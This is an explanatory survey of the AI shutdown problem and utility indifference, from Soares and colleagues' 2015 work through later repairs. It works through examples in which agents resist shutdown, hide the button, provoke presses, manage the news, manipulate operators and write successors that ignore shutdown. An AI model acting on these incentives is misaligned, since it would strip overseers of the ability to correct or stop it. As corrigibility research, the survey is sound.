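# Utility indifference and newer shutdown proposals: do the old failures recur?

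## The shutdown problem and what a solution must do

The shutdown problem is to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, and is otherwise useful. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The problem belongs to both AI safety and decision theory, and it took its present form when Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* what goal would give a machine no incentive to interfere with its own off-switch. They called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' efforts to correct it, and they took shutdown as their test case because it is a blunt form of correction and simple enough to express in equations. None of the goals they tried met all their requirements. Researchers have since proposed quite different agents, some of which do not maximise a utility function at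 all, and it is still unclear how much of the 2015 criticism applies to them.

Simple systems do not pose this problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It has no information that people could switch it off and no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The problem arises with an agent that can disable the shutdown code, block access to the button, talk its operators out of pressing it, or build other systems that have no button. Today's language-model agents mostly comply with shutdown requests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted such requests into recorded sessions of computing work. Across seven current models, the overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the set of tasks, and no model complied every time. Their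 test starts after a request has arrived, whereas the theory is mostly about what a more capable agent would do beforehand, while it can still affect whether the request comes.

### Why a goal gives a reason to stay on

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here the outcomes are trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. An agent can rarely be certain which trajectory an action will lead to, so each action is treated as a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories based on the agent's beliefs. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

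Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, has an example small enough to work by hand. Training has gone wrong, and an agent cares only about the number of paperclips it makes. Its operators want to switch it off. If the agent allows this, it makes 1 paperclip at the first timestep, and then there is a 0.9 probability that it shuts down at once and a 0.1 probability that it runs for one more timestep and makes 2 more. If it resists, the effort costs it the first paperclip, but the probability of the extra timestep rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The expected totals are:

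- Allow: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2 paperclips
- Resist: (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8 paperclips

An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists shutdown, even though its utility function has no term for survival, because running longer lets it make more paperclips. Here, resisting adds 80 percentage points to the probability of a timestep worth 2 paperclips, an expected gain of 1.6, so the agent would resist if doing so meant giving up fewer than 1.6 paperclips. The same reasoning applies to an agent that maximises facts discovered, money earned or patients treated, as long as staying on lets it achieve more. Following an earlier argument by Stephen Omohundro, Soares and colleagues hold that almost any utility function gives an agent maximising it an incentive to prevent shutdown.

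Whether staying on serves almost any goal is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that an agent may have several final goals, which could include respect for human wishes. Staying on may serve one of these goals without serving the whole set. He adds that preferences can be conditional. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk than not eat it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. A shutdown request is also evidence, since people who urgently make one have probably seen something going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about disasters should take that into account.

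These points are strong objections to the claim that every capable agent will resist. They are weaker when the agent's goals have come out wrong, which is the case a shutdown button is meant for. The operators' alarm gives the paperclip agent no reason to stop unless whatever alarms them also threatens paperclips. Soares and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which an agent aims to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what produces it. It would gladly learn from people whether opiates or stimulants please them more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them. Thorstad answers that an agent that does not always do what people want is very different from one so unconcerned that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right. The argument from expected utility shows what the second sort of agent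 would have reason to do, but nobody has yet established how often training would produce one.

Soares and colleagues reject adding a penalty for resisting shutdown because it leaves the original incentive to resist in place. A penalty needs a definition of resistance, and an agent that still gains from staying on has a reason to search for ways to do so that the definition doesn't cover. They want an agent that has nothing to gain from that search.

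### Five requirements, and the three that Thornley kept

The 2015 paper lists five requirements, or desiderata, for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. They appear below in plain words, along with the clauses that two later formulations keep.

| The agent should | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut down when someone presses the button | yes | yes | yes, for any form of request, in specified circumstances |
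| not prevent the press | yes | yes | yes |
| not cause the press | yes | yes | no |
| build only successors and subsystems that also obey shutdown | yes | no | no |
| otherwise pursue its normal goal | yes | yes | yes |

The ban on causing the button press exists because the easiest way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown is to make shutdown attractive to it, and a designer can overdo this. If the agent prefers shutdown to carrying on, and cannot reach the button itself, it has a reason to do deliberate harm so that its operators will press it. Thorstad drops the clause because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is always bad, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to invite it. One can accept this and still want to exclude an agent that does damage in order to be shut down.

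Thornley's formulation requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue goals competently. It has no requirement about successors. Thornley acknowledges that corrigibility in the 2015 sense would also require an agent to repair the button, to let people modify its architecture, and to keep doing both as it creates subagents and changes itself. His requirements do cover an agent that copies itself to another server to escape the button, since that is a way of resisting shutdown. But they do not cover an agent that, in the ordinary course of its work, writes a program that does not respond to the button, though adding that response would have taken little extra effort. When the operators press the button, the agent stops and the program keeps running. People disagree about whether a proposal may fairly leave such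 cases to some other safeguard.

The last requirement, on the normal goal, keeps the problem from being trivial, because a machine that does nothing meets the other four. Thornley adds a practical reason for it. If the only agents that reliably shut down are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that don't reliably shut down. But the requirement is in tension with the one on successors. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its creations obedient if it is meant to pursue its normal goal "otherwise", and they have no answer. Telling the agent to do whatever it takes would not work, because it could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it was still able to shut down.

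### Complete and incomplete preferences

The 2015 paper considers only goals that are utility functions, and using a utility function already assumes something about the agent's preferences. Thornley starts from weak preference: an agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if it ranks the first at least as high as the second. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X. Its preferences are complete if, for every pair of lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. Saying that a machine "prefers" X to Y is shorthand for saying that it reliably chooses X, while a machine that lacks a preference between them may choose either.

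An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, it ranks them equally, and any improvement to one, however slight, makes the agent prefer that option. For example, someone choosing between two identical cups of coffee is normally indifferent, and will prefer the left-hand cup if it becomes a penny cheaper. If the agent has a preferential gap, it ranks neither option at least as high as the other, and it still lacks a preference after some improvement or worsening of one of them. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it has a preferential gap between at least one pair of lotteries.

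A choice of ice cream can illustrate such a gap. Suppose you have no preference between pistachio and mint, but you prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If you were indifferent between pistachio and mint, you would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. But you may well still have no preference between those two, because pistachio and mint are different enough that a modest improvement to the mint doesn't settle the choice.

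No real-valued utility function can represent these preferences. Such a function *u* would have to give one flavour a higher number than another exactly when you prefer it. You have no preference between pistachio and mint, so neither number can be higher, which for real numbers means *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint). For the same reason, *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint with chips). Then *u*(mint) = *u*(mint with chips), but you prefer mint with chips to mint, which requires *u*(mint with chips) > *u*(mint). If we instead set mint at 1, pistachio at 1.5 and mint with chips at 2, the function correctly ranks mint with chips above mint, but it also ranks pistachio above mint and mint with chips above pistachio, and you have neither of those preferences. An agent that maximises the expectation of a real-valued utility function always has complete preferences.

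This has a large consequence for shutdown, which Thornley illustrates with an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectories are either short or long, and in each it discovers from 0 to 5 facts. A useful agent will prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. Suppose it lacks a preference between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them. If they are also transitive (whenever it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z), then it prefers a long trajectory with 3 facts to the short one with 3, and the short one with 3 to a long one with 1. So each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, and at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference between shutting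 down early and shutting down late.

Thornley proves separately that, under conditions most of which look innocuous, an agent that can influence the button reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and reliably tries to cause one if it prefers what follows a press. Designers can't count on the effort of tampering to deter the agent. He shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences, and enough patience to give up something now for more later, will in some cases sacrifice part of its goal at one timestep to prevent or cause a press at a later one. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

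An agent with preferential gaps could avoid the count of 36. Because its preferences are incomplete, it could rank the short trajectories among themselves and the long ones among themselves, but have no preference in any mixed pair. Thornley's later proposal builds on this possibility with an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

### When an old objection carries over

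Thornley uses his theorems as a guide to design. An agent that satisfies all of a theorem's conditions will behave as the theorem predicts, so an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them. For each condition, he asks whether one could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. Utility indifference adds a compensating term to the agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. This violates the condition that a preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other lotteries are available. Agents with preferential gaps violate completeness.

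The 2015 paper found that an agent built by utility indifference can still gain by arranging when the shutdown button is pressed, and that it will give up nothing to make the systems it builds obey shutdown. Each result is derived from premises about how that agent values its actions. If all of a result's premises hold for a new proposal, so does the result, even if the proposal uses different terms. If any premise fails, the old derivation no longer applies. The same bad behaviour might still arise in another way, but a critic would need a new argument to show it. So for each newer design, we have to ask which of these premises its agent still satisfies.

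## Utility indifference in 2015 and its two failures

The idea of a compensating term comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI whose loyalty is uncertain and a person with a finger on a detonator. The detonator alone gives little protection, since an AI that wants to defect will first neutralize the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it values an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection. The AI would then gain nothing by seizing the detonator, and trying to do so would add a step that could go wrong.

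The change applies to one event, X, which either happens or doesn't. Among possible worlds that share a history up to that point, it adjusts the utility of each world where X happens by subtracting the average utility of the worlds with X and adding the average utility of the worlds without it. The two groups then have the same average, so the AI has no preference about whether X happens. Designers need access to the utility function but don't need to understand it. Armstrong had in mind a random event that the AI could not influence, such as a quantum measurement that would set off the explosives with very high probability. Soares and colleagues applied the correction to the press of a shutdown button, which an agent often can influence, and the two failures below occur in their version.

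### The three-step model

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. Its operators then either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent makes an observation, o, which reveals whether they pressed it and may reveal other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. The agent has a probability for each observation given each a1, so it can predict how a1 affects the chance of a press. It finds the a2 with the highest utility for every pair of a1 and o, then picks the a1 with the highest expected utility, assuming that it will follow up with the best a2.

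The design uses two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is the operators' first attempt to write down their goals, and they want a shutdown button because they don't trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, measures how well the agent has shut down. In its simplest form, U_S equals c_high if the agent's second action is a shutdown and a lower number, c_low, otherwise.

Soares and colleagues take U_S as given, though they admit that this is unrealistic because safe shutdown is hard to specify. If operators press the shutdown button while an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building might require parts of the agent to run for days. The failures they found would arise even if the operators had specified U_S perfectly.

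### Why a fixed reward fails

The obvious way to join the two functions is to let the agent's overall utility, U, equal U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is one. On its own, U_S leads to the same choices whether shutting down is worth 1 or 1,000, as long as everything else is worth less. When the two are combined, the size of the reward matters, because before the press the agent compares futures in which U_N applies with futures in which U_S applies.

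Suppose that an agent has three possible first actions. It can work normally, which yields a U_N of 10 if there is no press and leaves a 0.5 chance of one. It can spend some effort on hiding the button, which reduces U_N to 9 and the chance of a press to 0.1. Or it can spend the same effort on provoking its operators, which also reduces U_N to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 0.9. The expected utility of each action is the chance of no press times U_N, plus the chance of a press times c_high:

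| First action | c_high = 5 | c_high = 10 | c_high = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Hide the button | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Provoke a press | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

With a reward of 5 the agent hides the button, and with a reward of 15 it provokes a press. These are instances of Theorems 1 and 2 of the 2015 paper. Theorem 1 covers any action that gives up some U_N to make a press less likely. The agent prefers such an action to its normal work if the shutdown reward is below a threshold for that action. Theorem 2 covers any action that gives up some U_N to make a press more likely, which the agent prefers if the reward is above a threshold. Here the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25, so with a reward between them the agent prefers its normal work to both actions.

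The gap between the thresholds depends on how much the interference reduces U_N. If hiding the button or provoking a press reduced U_N by only 0.1, the thresholds would be 9.775 and 10.025. The smaller the reduction, the closer the reward has to be to 10, the most U_N the agent could get without a press. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c_high at exactly that value.

*Corrigibility* notes two limits on what these theorems cover. Some actions that give up U_N and make a press of the shutdown button less likely are harmless. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to ensure that a program it writes obeys shutdown, and this might reassure its operators. There is also manipulation that doesn't reduce U_N, and this kind turns out to matter more.

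A more immediate difficulty is that the reward needed to keep an agent indifferent changes over time. If an agent starts out indifferent between shutdown and normal operation and then wins a lottery, it expects far more U_N from carrying on. The old reward is now too low, so the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. After a loss, the old reward is too high, and the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about rescaling two utility functions so that their expected values are equal. This can work for a moment, but the agent's options keep changing. The designers cannot know those options in advance, so the agent's utility function has to contain a rule for working out the reward.

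### The correcting term

The rule adds a term f to the shutdown utility. After a press, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a1), where

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a1 and the button is not pressed. E[U_S | pressed; a1] is the shutdown utility it expects if it takes a1 and the button is pressed. Adding the first quantity compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second is subtracted to cancel what the agent would gain by shutting down, which removes any reason to cause a press. In this version, U_S can be any function, including one that depends on the first action as well as the second. For example, it can give a very low score to an agent that shuts down but has left behind a machine that nobody can stop.

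The term f is the same number whatever second action the agent takes, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which is best. The definition therefore isn't circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. After a press, the agent picks the action with the highest U_S (Theorem 3), so an agent with this utility function, which Soares and colleagues call a U-agent, shuts down when someone presses the button.

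Before the press, its behaviour follows from three lines of algebra. If no press comes, U is just U_N, so

E[U | not pressed; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

If a press comes, U is U_S + f(a1). Writing out f, we get

E[U | pressed; a1] = E[U_S | pressed; a1] + E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The two U_S terms cancel, which leaves E[U_N | not pressed; a1] again. The agent therefore expects the same utility with a press as without one. Its overall expected utility is an average of two equal numbers, and the average is that same number however likely a press may be:

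E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1]

Theorem 4 relies mainly on this equation to show that a U-agent always chooses the first action with the highest E[U_N | not pressed; a1]. In the example above, working normally scores 10, while hiding the button and provoking a press each score 9. If the agent expects a U_S of 3 from shutting down after normal work, f is 7, and if it expects a U_S of 300, f is −290. The total after a press is 10 in both cases. The chance of a press therefore doesn't affect the calculation, so a U-agent won't give up even a little U_N just to change that chance.

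Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of belief. In choosing its first action, a U-agent behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button. The U-agent doesn't hold this false belief. It can predict a press as well as anyone, but the prediction doesn't influence what it does.

An expectation conditional on no press is defined only if there is some chance of no press. Armstrong saw the same difficulty in 2010. If the AI works out that one of the two outcomes is impossible, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A U-agent therefore can't evaluate an action that makes a press certain, but it can evaluate one that makes a press almost certain.

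### The successor problem

Suppose a U-agent is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power. If no one presses the button, U_N is 100 with this feature and 101 without it. If someone does, U_S is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000,000 if they carry on.

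| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 100 | 101 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correcting term f | 100 | 1,000,101 |
| Total after a press, U_S + f | 100 | 101 |

The U-agent writes the software that ignores the button because it expects 101 from that choice and 100 from the other, even in the case where its operators press the button and the machines keep going. The penalty of a million has no effect, because f grows by a million to cancel it and by 1 more to match the gain in U_N.

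Theorem 6 generalises this. If one first action has an expected U_N given no press that is ε higher than another's, and an expected U_S given a press that is δ lower, a U-agent prefers it, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. Given a press, choosing that action over the other changes expected U_S by −δ and f by δ + ε, for a net gain of ε. This applies to the choice of software, and also when the agent acquires new hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code, since keeping its shutdown behaviour intact will usually take at least a little effort.

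The minus sign in front of E[U_S | pressed; a1] causes the failure. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and concludes "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The minus sign stops the agent from seeking shutdown for its rewards by cancelling whatever the agent expects to get from U_S. But it cancels expected losses as well as gains, so an agent that foresees a disaster after the button is pressed also expects full compensation for it.

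Once the button is pressed, the agent acts on U_S alone, by Theorem 3. If U_S scores running machinery very low, the agent will try to stop the machines by any means it still has. But it wrote the software before the press, when none of this affected its choices, so it may have no way left to stop them.

Operators can't deter the agent by threatening to press the button, either. Even if they inspect the software and will almost certainly press the button if they find that it ignores shutdown, the U-agent still values that software at 101, because its valuation covers only the case in which no one presses the button. It would respond to a threat to cancel the project without pressing the button, since that would lower the U_N it expects without a press. Indifference also removes a motive that might have helped, because a U-agent will give up nothing to avoid a press and so won't take extra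 trouble over a program's obedience to reassure its operators.

This doesn't make a U-agent hostile to shutdown. If it gave up no utility by writing obedient software, the two options would tie and it might choose either. Soares and colleagues point out that the behaviour follows from their own requirement that the agent act exactly like a maximiser of U_N until the button is pressed. A true maximiser of U_N would also take the extra point.

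In 2010, Armstrong thought it natural that a self-improving AI would replace one indifferent utility function with another, but he warned that this was "not automatically true". By 2015, papers disagreed about whether his version of the method had this successor problem. Soares and colleagues wrote that it avoids the problem, whereas Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, listed the problem among the issues with indifference and suggested that a small tweak might resolve it.

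### Managing the news

By Theorem 4, a U-agent will give up nothing to make a press more or less likely, but it may give something up to influence the circumstances in which a press happens. Soares and colleagues give an example in which U_N is 10 if a coin comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails. The agent observes both how the coin landed and whether the button was pressed. It can either watch or build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin comes up tails.

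By Theorem 4, the agent values each action at the U_N that it expects given no press. If it only watches, the absence of a press carries no information about the coin:

- Watch: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin comes up heads, so given no press, heads is certain:

- Build the arm: (1 × 10) + (0 × 0) = 10

The U-agent builds the arm. The arm has no effect on the coin, which still comes up tails half the time. When it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. But f then gives the agent 10, the utility it expected without a press, so it receives the same utility for tails as it would have for heads.

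The description in Theorem 5 explains why. Someone certain that the button will not be pressed, who knows that an arm will press it if the coin lands tails, should conclude that the coin will land heads. A U-agent chooses as if it reasoned this way. Before the coin lands, it arranges for shutdown to follow bad news, and its valuation then excludes the bad news. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

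What matters is how closely a press is tied to the result of the coin. The overall chance of a press has no effect of its own, as the valuations for different arrangements show:

| Chance of a press after heads | Chance of a press after tails | Chance of heads given no press | Agent's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
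| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9 for every action makes no difference, as Theorem 4 implies. An arm that works nine times in ten is nearly as good as a perfect one. The arm is consistent with Theorem 4 because the theorem ranks actions by their expected U_N given no press, and the arm raises that expectation.

The agent will also accept a lower U_N to build the arm. If building it reduced U_N by 4.9, the agent would value the arm at 5.1 and still prefer it to watching. By the operators' measure, this is a bad choice. Watching gives a 50% chance of a U_N of 10, and the agent keeps running whichever way the coin lands. Building the arm gives a 50% chance of a U_N of 5.1 and a 50% chance of shutdown. A U-agent does pursue its normal goal until a press, in the sense of Theorem 5, but Soares and colleagues concede that it does so in an undesirable way.

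The problem gets worse as the prize becomes less likely. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a U_N of 1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected U_N of 0.001. If an arm presses the button after every loss, the U-agent values this gamble at 1,000 and prefers it to a certain 5, even though the gamble will almost surely end in shutdown. This violates the requirement that the agent not cause a press.

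In the last row of the table, the agent violates the opposite requirement. If someone else has installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent values leaving it in place at 0 and removing it at 5, so it would give up nearly 5 units of utility to remove it. This matters more when people play the arm's role. If U_N is wrong, the operators may want to press the button exactly when the agent achieves the outcomes that score highest under U_N. To the agent, their vigilance is then equivalent to the arm. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent would have an incentive to change the operators so that they no longer react this way.

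An agent can also use people in place of the other arm. If it can't reach its own button, it may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events turn out worse than it expected, so that its operators will press the button in those cases. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the same strategy, in which the agent terrifies the user after every setback. The example of the coin and arm looks harmless only because the arm is an easy and safe way to get the button pressed.

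### What each failure depends on

News management arises only if the agent judges an action by what it expects *given* the state of the button, and lets that condition change its estimate of everything connected with the button. An agent could instead ask what would happen if the button stayed unpressed whatever the coin did. The coin would then come up heads half the time with or without the arm, so the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching.

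The agent also needs a way to bind itself in advance. Suppose it has built nothing, sees tails, and still has time to reach for the button. If f now reflects what the agent has seen, the agent expects 0 whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by pressing. It also has no reason at that point to carry out a threat that would make it lose U_N. It therefore has to set up the arrangement before it sees the result, as a machine, a program or a resolution that it will keep when the time comes.

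For the same reason, the correcting term must not depend on the news. In the coin example it can't, since it depends only on the first action, and the agent observes the coin and the press together. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many steps would need a separate correction for every partial history, a complication they leave out. If the correction came after the agent had seen the coin, tails would count as 0 even after a press, and the arm would again be worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. In longer settings, then, the agent gains by tying the press to news it has not yet received when the press comes, for instance by letting the arm read the coin before the agent sees it.

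The 2015 paper says that this failure "may be fixable" and compares it to a known fault of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what you would expect to be true if you learned that you had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The paper suggests that counterfactual reasoning of the kind just described might remove the fault here, but leaves the details to later work. There may be a limit to what any repair can achieve. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a later forum post, argues that no agent can robustly meet both a weak condition of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition of sanity on choices between actions that make the event equally likely. For example, an arm that presses on tails and an arm that presses on heads each lead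 to a press half the time, yet a U-agent values one at 10 and the other at 0.

The successor problem has different premises. The agent must give zero weight to what happens after a press, and making its successors obey must reduce its utility by some ε, however small. If the agent gave U_S any positive weight, it would write the obedient software whenever the harm from disobedience, δ, was large enough to outweigh ε. If making successors obey did not reduce its utility, the agent would have no reason to leave obedience out.

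Neither of these premises involves conditional reasoning or commitments, so fixing news management does not necessarily solve the problem with successors. An agent could instead evaluate its options by what would happen if the button stayed unpressed. It would then no longer favor the arm, but it would still value software that ignores the button at 101 and software that obeys it at 100.

Soares and colleagues thought the successor problem "trickier to fix". The agent ignores the harm its creations would do after a press because it expects compensation for that harm, but the same compensation keeps it from wanting to prevent or cause a press. They suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S of this form would meet all their requirements, and suggested that a solution might have to give up maximising utility altogether. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later reported that workshops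 with mathematicians produced no really good idea, but that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into, for example, string theory.

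## Repairs that change the weights or the conditioning

The U-agent's two failures depend on different premises, so designers can change how much weight it gives to what happens after a button press, how it conditions on the button, or both.

### Fixed weights

Let v_N be the normal utility that an agent expects from an action given no press, and v_S the shutdown utility that it expects given a press. An agent that weighted these values by the real chances of the two cases could gain by changing the chances, which is why a fixed reward for shutdown fails. A fixed-weight agent instead maximises

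(1 − p) · v_N + p · v_S

where p is a constant that the designers choose. It stays the same however likely a press really is. With p = 0, the agent ranks its first actions just as a U-agent does. Thornley's later condition Neutrality+, which has an agent ignore the probabilities of running for a longer or shorter time, is a relative of this rule.

The agent in the earlier example can work normally for a U_N of 10, or it can hide the button or provoke a press, either of which gives a U_N of 9. If p is 0.1 and shutting down is worth c after any of these actions, working normally scores 9 + 0.1c and the other two score 8.1 + 0.1c. Normal work scores 0.9 higher whatever c is, so the designers don't have to find exactly the right reward for shutdown.

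The agent also has a reason to care whether its successors obey shutdown. Suppose a press has probability p, making a successor obey reduces U_N by ε, and leaving it disobedient reduces U_S after a press by δ. The agent makes the successor obey if pδ is greater than (1 − p)ε. With p = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 20, the expected benefit of obedience is 2 and the expected loss is 0.9, so the agent makes the successor obey. For a U-agent, the benefit is 0 and the loss is 1, so it doesn't.

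This protection depends on the scale of U_S. With p at 0.1, the harm δ has to be more than nine times ε. If the agent takes on a huge project in which obedient subordinates would lower U_N by 1,000 units, a δ of 20 has no effect, since the agent compares 0.1 × 20 = 2 with 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The designers could raise p or multiply U_S by a large constant, which have much the same effect, but the agent might then devote too much to obedience in small jobs. They need a U_S that scores a large loss of control far lower than a small one, which is harder to write.

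Fixed weights don't stop the agent from managing the news. The arm that presses the button on tails still raises v_N from 5 to 10. If shutting down is worth the same either way, the arm is worth an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the agent, which will give up almost 5 units of U_N to build it. Arbital, which calls this design "naive utility mixing", gives a starker example with p = 0.25. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. Similarly, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

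The agent also has a new way to manage the news, which a U-agent has no reason to use. Suppose some heavy machinery runs half the time, and U_S is 10 if the button is pressed while the machinery is idle and 0 if it is pressed while the machinery is running. A device that blocks the button whenever the machinery is running raises v_S from 5 to 10. With p at 0.1, that increase is worth 0.5 to the agent, so it would give up a little over half a unit of U_N to disable the button half the time.

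Making p match the real chance of a press doesn't help either. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the agent looks for an action that is best when p is held fixed and that also makes the real chance of a press equal to p. The asteroid example in Arbital's entry shows that such an action may not exist. If p is 10%, the best plan is to press if the asteroid strikes, but this makes the real chance of a press 99%. If p is 99%, the best plan is to press unless the asteroid strikes, which makes the real chance 1%. If p is 1%, the first plan is best again, so the agent keeps alternating between the two.

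### Asking what would happen if the button were set from outside

The other repair changes the definitions of v_N and v_S. In Judea Pearl's notation, E[U_N | do(not pressed); a1] is the normal utility the agent would expect if something outside its model of the world set the button to "not pressed". The usual causes of a press would no longer affect the button, and everything that doesn't depend on the button would stay the same.

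Setting the button by hand gives the agent no information about the coin, so using the arm is worth no more than watching. The device that blocks the button is also useless, because the machinery still runs half the time when the button is set to "pressed".

Designers can combine this valuation with fixed weights. The table shows what four agents gain by building the arm, before any cost, and by writing obedient software when ε is 1 and δ is 20.

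| Agent | Gain from the arm | Gain from obedient software |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, p = 0 (the U-agent) | 5 | −1 |
| Conditional, p = 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Counterfactual, p = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Counterfactual, p = 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Only the last agent avoids both failures. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call a version with equal weights "causal indifference" and credit it to a 2016 post by Taylor.

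Its weakness is that the agent plans for situations that may never occur. Suppose its operators are certain to press the button, and a stranger offers to take 1 unit of U_N from the agent now and return 2 if the button's signal reads "not pressed". When calculating expected U_N, the agent imagines the signal set to "not pressed", so it expects a gain of 1 and accepts. In fact it will lose 1. If the payment depends instead on whether the operators physically push the button, the agent still knows that they will, and it refuses. The agent's choice therefore depends on exactly which variable the designers treat as the button, and anyone who can tie a payment to that variable can exploit the agent.

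Arbital's entry reports a suspicion that such an agent could misbehave in ways beyond making strange deals, because it assigns near-zero probability to the world it is actually in. Once its model cuts the button off from the button's causes, the agent can no longer properly use the connection between the button and everything else. It may have to plan for a world in which people pushed the button and nothing registered.

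### Armstrong's designs

Armstrong's 2010 paper tied the correction to an event that the AI couldn't influence, which rules out an arm. For self-improving systems, he relied partly on inspection. If the correction is a separate, centrally coded filter on the utility function, people can check that it is still there after the AI rewrites itself. In his 2015 paper, the agent itself calculates the compensation when the button is pressed. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, regards this as a major insight.

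Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) set out several further methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, using the example of a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to visitors old enough to drink, and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are old enough, and a visitor's looks are misleading a third of the time. Staff check 1% of visitors and fine the robot 1 for each mistake. The robot expects about 0.5 per visitor if it judges them by their looks and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. It can do this because it decides who gets the wristbands that are supposed to control its later behaviour.

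One remedy makes the reward for serving drinks depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. The robot can't change the answer, so it goes back to judging who is old enough. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this isn't useful when people want to control the agent through the actual event. An off-switch is such a case, because an agent built this way would shut down if its operators would have pressed the button under some default policy, whether or not they actually pressed it.

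The method closest to the U-agent is one that they call seamless transition. When the agent's reward function changes from R to R′, it receives a single correction:

V*(R) − V(R′)

The first term is the most R that the agent could have expected without the change, and the second is the R′ that it now expects. They prove that the agent maximises R until the change and R′ afterwards. So before the change it does nothing for the sake of R′, and it has the U-agent's problem with successors. They also concede that the correction "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε)V(R′), for a small ε. The total after the change is then V*(R) + εV(R′), so the agent benefits slightly from a higher V(R′). But if it can influence whether the change happens, it also has a small reason to bring the change about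 when V(R′) is positive and to prevent it when V(R′) is negative.

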